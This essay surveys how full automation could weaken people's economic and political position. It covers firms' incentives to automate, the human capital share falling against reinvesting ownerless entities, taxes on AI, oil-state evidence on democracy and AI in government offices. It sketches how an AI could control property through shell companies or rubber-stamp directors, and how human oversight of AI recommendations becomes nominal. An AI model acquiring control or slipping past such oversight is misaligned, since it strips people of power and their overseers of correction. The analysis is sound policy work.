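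Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income does not change a firm's incentive to automate, because it adds the same amount to sales whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits does not change the incentive either. A tax on each automated task does change it if the tax equals the loss to other firms, which is $36 in this example.

But the trap for owners depends on AI being only moderately cheaper than people. If AI did the task for $10, each firm would save $90, and if every firm automated, each would end up $42 better off per task despite the lost customers. Owners would then have no common interest in holding back, while workers would lose as much as before. In a fuller version, where each further task is harder to automate, firms can still automate more than is in their own interest, but very cheap AI makes it less likely that owners will have selfish reasons to stop.

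The model also assumes that displaced workers recover less than their old pay. If they found better-paid jobs, η would exceed 1, automation would create customers, and firms would automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that earlier technologies often had this effect eventually, but point out that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. In the basic model, owners also spend nothing on the firms' products. If they spent their gains on data centres or yachts, demand would mostly shift to other goods rather than disappear, which would protect the economy as a whole but not the people who had lost their wages.

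A similar dilemma can arise over oversight. The reviewer in the earlier example costs $600 a day and saves $1,000, a net gain of $400. Suppose that if only one firm drops review, it releases new features faster and takes $700 a day of profit from its rival, which leaves it $300 ahead. If both firms drop review, neither takes anything from the other and each loses $400. A firm that keeps review while its rival drops it loses $700, so both drop it. Now suppose that customers also notice the errors, and that a firm without review loses $500 a day to a more careful rival. Dropping review alone then leaves a firm $200 a day worse off, so it will keep review if its rival does. Whether competition erodes oversight depends on how much customers punish mistakes compared with how much they reward speed. They can punish mistakes only if they notice them and know which firm was at fault.

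In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) sets out two conditions for competition to have this structure. Automating, or dropping review, must be profitable for each firm whatever the others do, and all the firms must end up worse off than if none had done it. Somebody has to check both conditions in each industry, because fierce competition alone does not show that they hold. Dasdan also shows that firms that deal with one another repeatedly can sustain restraint, as governments can, if they can detect cheating. Firms can easily see one another's prices and products, but it is much harder for them to observe whether a rival's engineers really read the code.

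Dasdan's main historical example is working time. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week within a century. Output per hour in the United States rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, yet annual hours per worker fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan's explanation is that firms had to expand output because their rivals did, though people may also have preferred more goods to more leisure. Over a longer period hours fell further, despite competition throughout. Annual hours in industrial countries went from over 3,000 in 1870 to between about 1,350 and 1,900 in 2000. Dasdan cites economists who attribute most of the later difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour rules, which unions in declining industries had pressed for to share out the remaining work.

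## Could people keep their position through what they own?

European workers could take some of the gains from machinery as shorter hours because employers still needed them. If machines did nearly all the work, people would need an income other than wages, and the most obvious source is property. Retired people already live on their savings, and Hanson expects humanity to do the same, protected by the law. But other owners might save more, so people could lose their position even if nobody stole from them.

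### Richer every year, with a smaller share

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that all capital returns 10 per cent a year. People own 90 per cent of it and spend four points of the return, so their wealth grows by 6 per cent a year. The other 10 per cent belongs to entities that answer to no person and reinvest everything, so their wealth grows by 10 per cent. The human share falls to half after *t* years, where

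9 × (1.06/1.10)^*t* = 1

which gives *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.06), or about 59 years. By then human wealth has grown about 32-fold, and so has the amount people spend each year. After another 59 years they own only a tenth of all capital. This is relative disempowerment with rising comfort.

If the entities start with 1 per cent of capital instead of 10, people's share takes about twice as long to fall to half, 124 years. People's spending also has a large effect on the timing. If the entities start with 10 per cent but people spend only one percentage point of their return, the fall takes about four times as long, 241 years.

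The example assumes that people earn as much on their capital as the entities do. Beren (2024) gives reasons to doubt this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Fast growth creates new kinds of capital that existing owners do not understand, and much of the growth happens in young firms that outsiders cannot easily buy into. An index fund of large companies misses most start-ups. If people earned 8 per cent while the entities earned 10, and people still spent four percentage points of that return, the human share would fall to half in about 39 years.

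### Owners that answer to nobody

Some institutions already come close to having no owner. The company that runs most IKEA stores belongs to a Dutch foundation, which has no shareholders, although people sit on its board. American law requires many foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. In the example, this rule would make a foundation's wealth grow more slowly than people's. But in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect full automation to push returns far above 5 per cent, which would make the rule almost meaningless. If capital returned 30 per cent and people still spent two-fifths of the return, their wealth would grow by 18 per cent a year and the foundation's by 25 per cent.

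A state can also accumulate capital, but its wealth counts as human-controlled only if citizens control the state. Shareholders in a company run by AI might be unable to tell what it is doing. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, suggests that large technology companies are forerunners of such companies, since they spend heavily on improving themselves and give shareholders very little control.

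American law does not treat AI systems as persons who can own property, but legal scholars have described a possible way round this. Someone could found two limited liability companies whose rules put software in charge, make each company a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. The software would then control whatever the companies owned.

Lawmakers in several US states want to prevent AI systems from owning property. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that at least nine state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted such laws. Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) describes an Ohio bill that would also bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business. These laws would stop software from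 holding property in its own name, but they would do much less to stop an AI from controlling property through a company whose human directors approve whatever it recommends.

The arithmetic also holds without ownerless entities. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the AI industry might belong to a few people who already consume as much as they want and reinvest the rest. Humanity would then still own everything, but most people would lose their share to those few.

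### How little most people own

Ownership is already very unequal. The richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent, according to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* (2026). In the United States, the top 1 per cent of households held 31.7 per cent of all wealth in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). The poorer half of US households held 1.1 per cent of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

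Suppose that all income came from capital and that people received it in proportion to their present wealth. The poorer half of the world would get 2 per cent of income, down from a little under 10 per cent today. If world income also grew tenfold, they would still be about twice as well off on average as they are now, even without transfers. But economic growth alone would give no income from capital to people who own nothing, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

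Owning a home might not help much either. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, rather than the land itself. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

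### Frozen ranks or a widening gap

Rudolf Laine, who wrote about the intelligence curse with Drago, has argued that capital will matter more than ever once AI can replace labour. At present, it is hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had far more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it. Laine credits SpaceX's intense culture and outstanding staff. With AI, he argues, anyone who can pay for the computing power could copy the best AI engineer. Rich people could then turn money directly into results, and people without money would lose their main way to get ahead.

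According to Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, if everyone gets equally good investment advice from AI, all fortunes grow at the same rate and the order of rich and poor never changes.

Laine thinks people could still be comfortable, because even modest generosity might be enough in a very rich world. If American billionaires gave away 1 per cent of their wealth, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to reach $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take 117 years at 10 per cent annual growth, or about 16 years if wealth doubled every year.

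Trammell and Patel expect the wealth gap to widen. They argue that capital accumulation has so far corrected itself. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers become plentiful, their owners earn less on each one and workers earn more. If robots can use the extra hammers, this correction stops. The rich also tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Such companies recently held 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Trammell and Patel conclude that, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest and save most, or to their heirs. If capital returns 10 per cent a year, the wealth of someone who spends one point of that and reinvests the rest will grow about 16 times as much over a century as the wealth of someone who spends four.

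The economist Brian Albrecht thinks they move too quickly to an extreme case. He argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) that the labour share can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps growing faster than labour income for ever. Capital can grow without limit only if the return never drops below what savers demand. Fast progress raises this minimum return because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, each new machine has to earn at least 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist.

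This is a good reason to doubt that the labour share will reach zero, but Albrecht accepts that capital's share might rise to 70 or 80 per cent. A person with no savings would then have to live on part of the remaining 20 or 30 per cent, so property would still matter much more than it does now.

### When more money buys less land

People whose wealth is growing could still become poor if the prices of the things they need rise faster. Land could be one of those things because its supply is almost fixed, whereas companies can build more factories.

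Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to owners of natural resources. If that share and the supply of resources both stay constant, rents rise as fast as total income. In the 59-year example, total income grows about 57-fold and human spending 32-fold, so people who spend the same fraction of their budget on land can rent only 56 per cent as much of it as before. After 200 years they are more than 100,000 times as rich in money, but the same fraction of their budget rents less than a hundredth as much land.

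Better farming might still feed people from such a small area, and machines might get most of their energy from deserts or space. People who own land would also collect the higher rents. The danger is greatest for those who rent their homes and live on shares or a fixed payment.

Korinek's model from 2018 has a similar result. People and machines both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. If machines keep getting more productive, the human population shrinks towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

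- machines have no property rights, so people own everything, including the machines;
- machines have no use for the fixed resources that human goods require;
- machines need something that only human labour can help to make.

Korinek also argues that an economy could run without human customers, contrary to a common reassurance, because machines could produce for other machines. Assadi's proposal to give AI systems property conflicts with the first of the three conditions, that machines own nothing.

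### Owners who kept their property, and owners who lost it

Britain's landowners lived on rents for centuries, but they lost their dominance as a class. In 1677 the Grosvenor family acquired fields west of London through a marriage. The fields became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in the country. Beren points out, though, that aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, yet faded to a minor role within one or two centuries, often peacefully. Most of the growth took place in factories and railways, which made new people rich. Taxes later took a large part of what the landowners had left. British death duties on the largest estates reached 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent after the Second World War.

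Japan's samurai lost their income much faster. They received hereditary payments for military service, although the country had been at peace for more than two centuries. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed them as soldiers. Three years later it forced them to exchange their payments for bonds, which paid most of them less, and inflation then reduced the bonds' value. Some samurai rebelled in 1877, and the new conscript army defeated them.

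After the Second World War, the Japanese government, under American occupation, bought out the country's absentee landlords with payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. Farming did not suffer, because the tenants already did the work.

Uganda had a very different experience in 1972, when its dictator, Idi Amin, expelled tens of thousands of Asians and gave many of their businesses to his supporters. The owners had also managed these businesses, many of which then failed. The economy shrank, and a later government invited the owners back and returned property to them.

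These cases suggest that expropriation does the least damage when the owners only collect income. People living on shares in automated companies would be more like Japan's landlords than Uganda's shopkeepers, so expropriating them would probably do less damage. Hanson's argument would then depend on the fear that robbery of one group would spread to other owners. In Japan, the losses of the samurai and the landlords did not prevent decades of rapid growth. However, defeat in war and a foreign army made the land reform possible, and many other landlords have kept their land after they stopped being useful.

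### The comparison with horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of human workers with what happened to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Comparative advantage did not protect these animals, because tractors and lorries did their work for less than it cost to feed them. Farmers therefore bred fewer and sent many to slaughter.

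Horses, however, did not own the land that fed them. Around 1915, feeding American horses and mules took roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, and farmers used that land for something else when they switched to tractors. If the horses had owned the land and the courts had upheld their title, they could have kept eating without working. People can own land, vote, and decide for themselves whether to have children, so they need not end up like the horses if they lose their jobs.

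But only people who own property differ from horses in this way. Those with neither savings nor wages would depend on others' goodwill or on politics. Goodwill did help horses a little, and the United States now has more than six million, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them. Those horses still live where their owners choose and have no say in how many there will be.

### Spreading ownership and taxing AI

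Governments could give everyone a stake before wages fall. Korinek and Lockwood consider sovereign wealth funds, in which the state invests on behalf of its citizens, and universal basic capital, which gives people their own stakes in AI companies. Such schemes work better if they start early, because a fund started when people lost their jobs would grow too slowly to support them in time. Suppose a country's capital is worth five years of national income and a public fund owns a fifth of it. If the fund pays out 4 per cent of its value a year, each person gets 4 per cent of average income, or $3,600 where the average is $90,000. If the fund earns 10 per cent a year and the population is stable, the payment would take about 36 years to reach $30,000.

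Giving people their own shares makes them less dependent on the government, but they may sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled many of the most valuable companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that an automated society might have to limit how much of their capital people can spend, because anyone who spent it all would have no wages to start again with.

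Taxes could provide an income without spreading ownership. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption while people still do most of the consuming. If AI systems later absorb most resources for their own purposes, the government would have to tax capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since a bigger harvest now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual rate depends only on how much people prefer present to future consumption, and is about 4 per cent of the capital. A tax at this rate would stop the decline in the original example. Even if the government spent all the revenue, the entities' wealth would grow by about 5.6 per cent a year, slightly slower than people's 6 per cent.

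Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, want researchers to study a tax on the use of AI models. Companies often charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the tax would be a percentage of the bill. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so countries without AI companies could benefit too. Cloud computing companies, which run the models, would check the token counts. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the system from the inside. One unsolved problem is how to tax people who run models on their own machines.

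To avoid discouraging investment, the proposal exempts businesses that use AI to produce other goods or services. Korinek and Lockwood support this exemption for the period when people are still the main consumers. But a company that replaced its accountants with AI agents would then pay no token tax on the agents' work. The tax could help support people who had lost their jobs, but it would not make employers less willing to replace them.

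Trammell and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital, ideally a worldwide one, because owners can easily move new investment abroad. Suppose a low-tax and a high-tax country start with equal capital, and owners reinvest all their returns in the low-tax one. If capital returns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If capital returns 100 per cent, this will happen within a year. Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would lead people to save less, leaving workers with fewer machines and lower wages. This objection matters most while people still live on wages. Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Owners cannot move land abroad, but if land and other natural resources still bring in only about 5 per cent of income, a tax on them cannot raise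 more than that.

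## Do states that need their citizens less serve them worse?

Taxes on AI would help people who had lost their wages only if governments spent the money on them. The argument from dependence and the intelligence curse both predict that governments would be less willing to do this once they no longer needed those people's work. The nearest thing to a test is the record of oil-rich countries.

### Oil and democracy

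In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion and earlier form of government. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 lowered a country's score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory of the rentier state, because farming employs many people and its profits go mostly to private owners. The effect of oil was larger in poor countries. A new oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

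If rulers concede power because they need people's taxes, governments that rely more on taxes should be more democratic, and in Ross's data they were. An extra ten percentage points of revenue from personal and corporate taxes was associated with a democracy score 0.2 points higher. But controlling for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by only 17 per cent. Ross suggests that oil money also pays for patronage and security forces. A government with oil may therefore ignore its citizens because it does not need their taxes, or because it can afford to buy them off and police them.

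Oil countries may also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. A country with a weak state, for example, might fail both to develop other industries and to become democratic. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past, and when Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) makes such comparisons for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, using data going back to 1800. In eight of them, democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher. In 19 it tended to be stronger, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

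In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that most of those two centuries provide no evidence about oil's effect on democracy. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a few Western companies took most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often.

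Andersen and Ross also object to comparing oil countries only with their own pasts. If oil countries' democracy scores rose from 30 to 40 out of 100 while other countries' rose from 30 to 60, the oil countries would have gained ten points, but they might have gained 30 without oil.

The timing supports the rentier theory, because several countries already had plenty of oil before the 1970s and what changed was who received the money. But the estimated effect is modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when the change is assumed to begin. Andersen and Ross think this understates the effect on dictatorships, because the average includes democracies, which oil does not seem to harm.

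If oil income holds democracy back, countries that lose it should become more democratic. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, while protests and competitive elections became more common. Before the peak, the scores had followed the general trend, so an earlier political change probably does not explain the rise. This is good evidence that rulers concede more when they lose income that does not come from their citizens. It does not show whether they conceded because they needed taxes again or because they could no longer afford the army's loyalty.

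Studies disagree about how oil affects democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined earlier results and found that oil tends to go with less democracy, but that the link varies between regions. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found no robust long-run effect. Research by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. He argues that oil lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear voters. AI would have this effect only if the state owned much of the AI industry, because otherwise the money to help the poor would have to come from the rich.

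### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Oil seems to keep dictatorships in place more than it brings down democracies. *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024) estimates that giant oil and gas discoveries reduce a dictator's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent. Caselli and Tesei found that resource windfalls made moderately entrenched dictatorships harsher but had no effect on democracies. Masi and Ricciuti's *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no oil shock. Oil reduced democracy in most of the 12 in the long run, but not in those that were already highly democratic.

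Norway fits this pattern. It had a parliament from 1814 and votes for nearly all adults from 1913, more than half a century before it found oil in 1969. By contrast, before oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar relied on merchants for money, and the merchants had some say in return. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made both governments less accountable to these merchants. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, but its emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years.

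Norway was also rich before it found oil, so its institutions may not fully explain its success. Botswana was very poor but democratic when it found large diamond deposits in 1967, and Swenson and Schmoll (2026) point out in *Ballots over Barrels* that it did not become less democratic. In *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz describe a related view that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has. If this also applies to AI, today's established democracies start from a good position. But Venezuela is no longer a democracy, though it had been one with oil for four decades when Hugo Chávez took office in 1999.

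In Guyana, a more recent case, ExxonMobil found oil in 2015, and average income has tripled since production began in late 2019. In 2020 the government lost an election and refused for five months to hand over power. Swenson and Schmoll, who interviewed 11 politicians, officials and other experts, blame the refusal on ethnic divisions and a winner-takes-all presidency, both of which long predate the discovery of oil. They found no sign that oil money had built up the police or created a large class of state employees. In 2024 the government announced free university tuition and a cash grant of $1,000, and in 2025 a new party came second after promising voters more of the oil money. Elections gave politicians a reason to share income that voters' work had not produced, though Guyana has not produced oil for long enough to judge its effect on the state.

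A government can also deny people power and still look after them. Saudi Arabia and Oman provide free schooling and health care, and in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates 80 to 90 per cent of working citizens have government jobs. Irwin, Wu and Barez are wrong to argue that most citizens of rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. These citizens live well but have little influence, which is close to relative disempowerment.

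The Gulf states depend most on the work of foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the Emirates but have far fewer rights than citizens. As with slavery, leverage explains this gap better than usefulness does. The government can deport foreign workers who strike, but it cannot easily deport discontented citizens, who might threaten the ruling family. A shared national identity probably also plays a part.

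### Why governments extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson's model attributes the spread of the vote in Europe to fear of revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), which Ova cites as the model's empirical counterpart. They studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in other countries to measure the threat. Such events can alarm a government and encourage its opponents, but voting reform at home is unlikely to have caused them. Aidt and Jensen found that these events made governments more likely to extend the vote, even after allowing for several other explanations. But news of a revolution spreads democratic ideas, so some reformers may have acted out of sympathy rather than fear.

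Evidence from within Britain supports the idea that fear of revolution contributed to reform. Aidt and Raphaël Franck's *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) found that places close to the threshing-machine riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831.

Competition between parties is a rival explanation for the extension of the vote, but in Britain the parties were also responding to popular pressure. Governments may also have extended the vote because they needed mass armies. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle" before nearly all men got the vote in 1909. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 and kept a voting system that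 favoured the rich until 1918. Military service strengthened people's claim to a vote but did not guarantee them one.

Fear of revolution and the need for conscripts don't explain votes for women very well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, although hardly anyone expected them to revolt and nobody planned to conscript them. Persuasion and politicians' hopes of winning new supporters must also have played a part.

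Our expectations about automation should depend partly on which explanation is right. Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* suggests that democracy may not outlast the economic conditions that helped it spread. That is most plausible if governments extended the vote because they feared revolt or needed soldiers, since automated forces would reduce both pressures. If parties extended it to win elections, they would keep that motive for as long as governments that lost elections left office.

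Democracy may also outlast the conditions that created it. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. But both still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so these cases show only that democracy can survive when a state stops depending on its citizens in one way.

Governments that depend on their citizens to a similar degree can treat them quite differently. Ova compares the United States, Britain and Finland using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. In 2019, their figures before taxes and benefits were almost identical, between 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the figure was 0.395 in the United States, 0.366 in Britain and 0.273 in Finland. All three governments are funded mainly by their citizens' work, so dependence alone cannot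 explain why Finland redistributes so much more.

### Police, soldiers and officials who refuse

Machines already make it easier to control protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China with records of government purchases. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. To test whether it worked, the researchers looked at kinds of weather in which people protest more. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in the technology than elsewhere.

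Governments that use facial recognition still need police officers to make arrests, and the technology does not prevent all protest. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns. Police traced and detained some of them, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The virus was already spreading widely and the lockdowns were damaging the economy, so the protests may not have been decisive.

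*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that AI would make authoritarian rulers secure: they would face more redundant and discontented citizens, they would rely on systems that might escape their control, and every state is increasingly vulnerable to hackers.

Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In February 1986 troops in the Philippines refused to attack the crowds blocking their tanks, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country within days. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government replaced and later imprisoned him, and other units killed at least hundreds of people. A refusal protects people only if enough others join in or the ruler cannot quickly replace those who refuse.

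Officials can make an order politically damaging even when they cannot stop it. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned less than ten months later. If a machine had carried out the dismissal, no resignations would have alerted the public.

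Developers could train machines to refuse illegal orders, and such machines might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. But drones running the same software would probably all respond to an order in the same way, whereas soldiers can each judge it for themselves. Whoever controlled the software could also change it overnight, without winning over or replacing a thousand soldiers.

### AI in government offices

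Governments are starting to use AI in ordinary office work. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for AI-assisted writing in ten sources of government documents and found almost none in 2021 but clear signs in four of them by 2026. Officials give up much less when they use AI to draft a document than when they let it decide who receives benefits.

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) traces six systems that American states and counties use in areas such as unemployment benefits, child welfare and homelessness. The systems' practical purpose, appeal procedures and legal basis tended to shift from helping people towards controlling them. The more stable features included human oversight and who bore the consequences of errors.

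However, oversight can be stable and still be weak. Michigan's MiDAS system, launched in 2013, accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement and was wrong about roughly 40,000 of them. The state needed only one administrative decision to start it, but undoing the damage took nine years of litigation. The case ended in a $20 million settlement, or about $500 each if all 40,000 had shared it equally. A different arrangement has also lasted in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score before making their own decisions about child welfare cases, and published figures show how often they overrule the score.

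Dedyaev argues that the shift towards control happens because agencies can count money saved more easily than crises prevented. New York's labour department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud, but could not document the figure for state auditors. Los Angeles County uses AI to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. If the system makes a mistake, someone gets help they did not need, and in four years it has not shifted towards control. Dedyaev studied only six systems and judged all the evidence alone, so these patterns are tentative.

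None of the six cases shows a government neglecting people because it had stopped needing them. Unemployed people and poor families already had little leverage before AI arrived. But MiDAS shows that automation can spread a harmful policy quickly and that courts may take a long time to correct it.

Officials may also keep their posts but have little control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people who review AI recommendations need enough information, skill and time, and must be able to refuse in practice. An official who has to approve 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Dedyaev cites Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The survey found that this oversight often gave people no meaningful control.

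Governments have a reason to keep officials properly involved in decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that automated administration can weaken citizens' grounds for accepting an agency's authority. A government that relies on people to pay taxes and follow rules willingly would lose some of that cooperation if they stopped accepting its decisions, though the loss would matter less if enforcement became cheaper.

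### How far the comparison with oil goes

Oil harmed democracy mainly after governments had taken the profits from private companies. AI profits would go first to private companies, many of them American, and governments would have to tax them. Ireland may therefore be a closer comparison than Saudi Arabia. In recent years it has raised more than a quarter of its tax revenue from company profits, much of it from a few American technology and drug companies, and has increased spending on public services. The comparison is limited, though, because most Irish adults still have jobs and pay tax on their wages.

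Norway's experience is only partly reassuring, because its government still needs its citizens for much of its revenue. Swenson and Schmoll cite research suggesting that an advanced market economy may protect a country from the political harm that oil can do. One likely reason is that people in such an economy can earn a living without the government's favour. Oil leaves most of their jobs in place, whereas AI that replaced human labour would take away both their independent incomes and the government's need for their work. No established democracy has been through that, so we cannot judge from the good record of democracies with oil whether they would survive it.

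## Would people notice and act while they still have leverage?

If voters limited automation while governments and firms still needed them, they would not have to find out whether democracy can survive full automation. To do this, they would have to see the change coming and agree on a response before losing the means to enforce it. Some of the people who build the technology think trying to limit it would be pointless.

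### The claim that nobody can stop automation

Mechanize is an American start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put up barriers, they say, but the water will still reach the valley floor.

Part of their evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. The rest of their evidence is failed attempts to control technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years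 as the software spread over the internet.

Barnett and colleagues accept that some countries have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Human cloning appears to be a genuine counterexample, but they say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, while machines that replace workers would do so much sooner. Even with a better vacuum cleaner, a person can clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. They conclude that a country that refuses such machines will quickly fall far behind, and that people should welcome full automation for the wealth and medical cures it will bring.

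Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people have steered technology before. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and governments subsidised wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal. He also objects that the Mechanize view can't be disproved, because its supporters can say of any abandoned technology that its advantage was not decisive. This is only partly right, because we can estimate in advance how quickly a technology brings benefits and whether it has substitutes, and by that standard AI would be very hard to give up. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Barnett and colleagues end by advertising for engineers and Drago co-founded an AI company.

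But Barnett and colleagues grant that rules can delay a technology, and a long delay could do a lot of good. Public investment funds would need decades to grow, so 20 more years of wages could determine whether people ever get a decent income from one. People would also go those 20 years without some of the cures. Drago thinks people should act now because workers will pay for tools that keep them competitive with machines only while they have wages to spend.

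### When societies held back a technology

Rulers have often protected workers from machines. In the seventeenth century, many European cities banned automatic looms because they feared unrest, according to the Japanese research institute RIETI. As late as the early nineteenth century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna, as the think tank FEPS recounts in a review of Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap*.

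These bans fit the argument from rulers' interests. But *Book review*, another discussion of Frey's book, notes that competition between states made governments more willing to permit new machines. Governments today again face both worried workers at home and rivals abroad. Oxford Martin School's *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* points out, however, that today's workers can vote, unlike the Luddites, who had no political rights.

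Societies have also given up technologies worth billions. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines three cases. Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of that in cost, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it. Safety rules made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Researchers did not deliberately infect volunteers with Covid to test a vaccine until several vaccines had passed ordinary trials, though earlier trials of this kind might have saved more than a month and many thousands of lives.

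Part of the explanation is that regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something that turns out well. Restraint can also reinforce itself. When companies built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive. Something similar might happen if a country reserved certain jobs for people, because nobody there would gain experience of running those services without staff.

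However, AI Impacts doubts that these cases show strong resistance to temptation, because it is unclear who could have kept the gains. A country that cooled the planet would share any gains with every other country, whereas an employer who automates a clerk's job keeps the savings.

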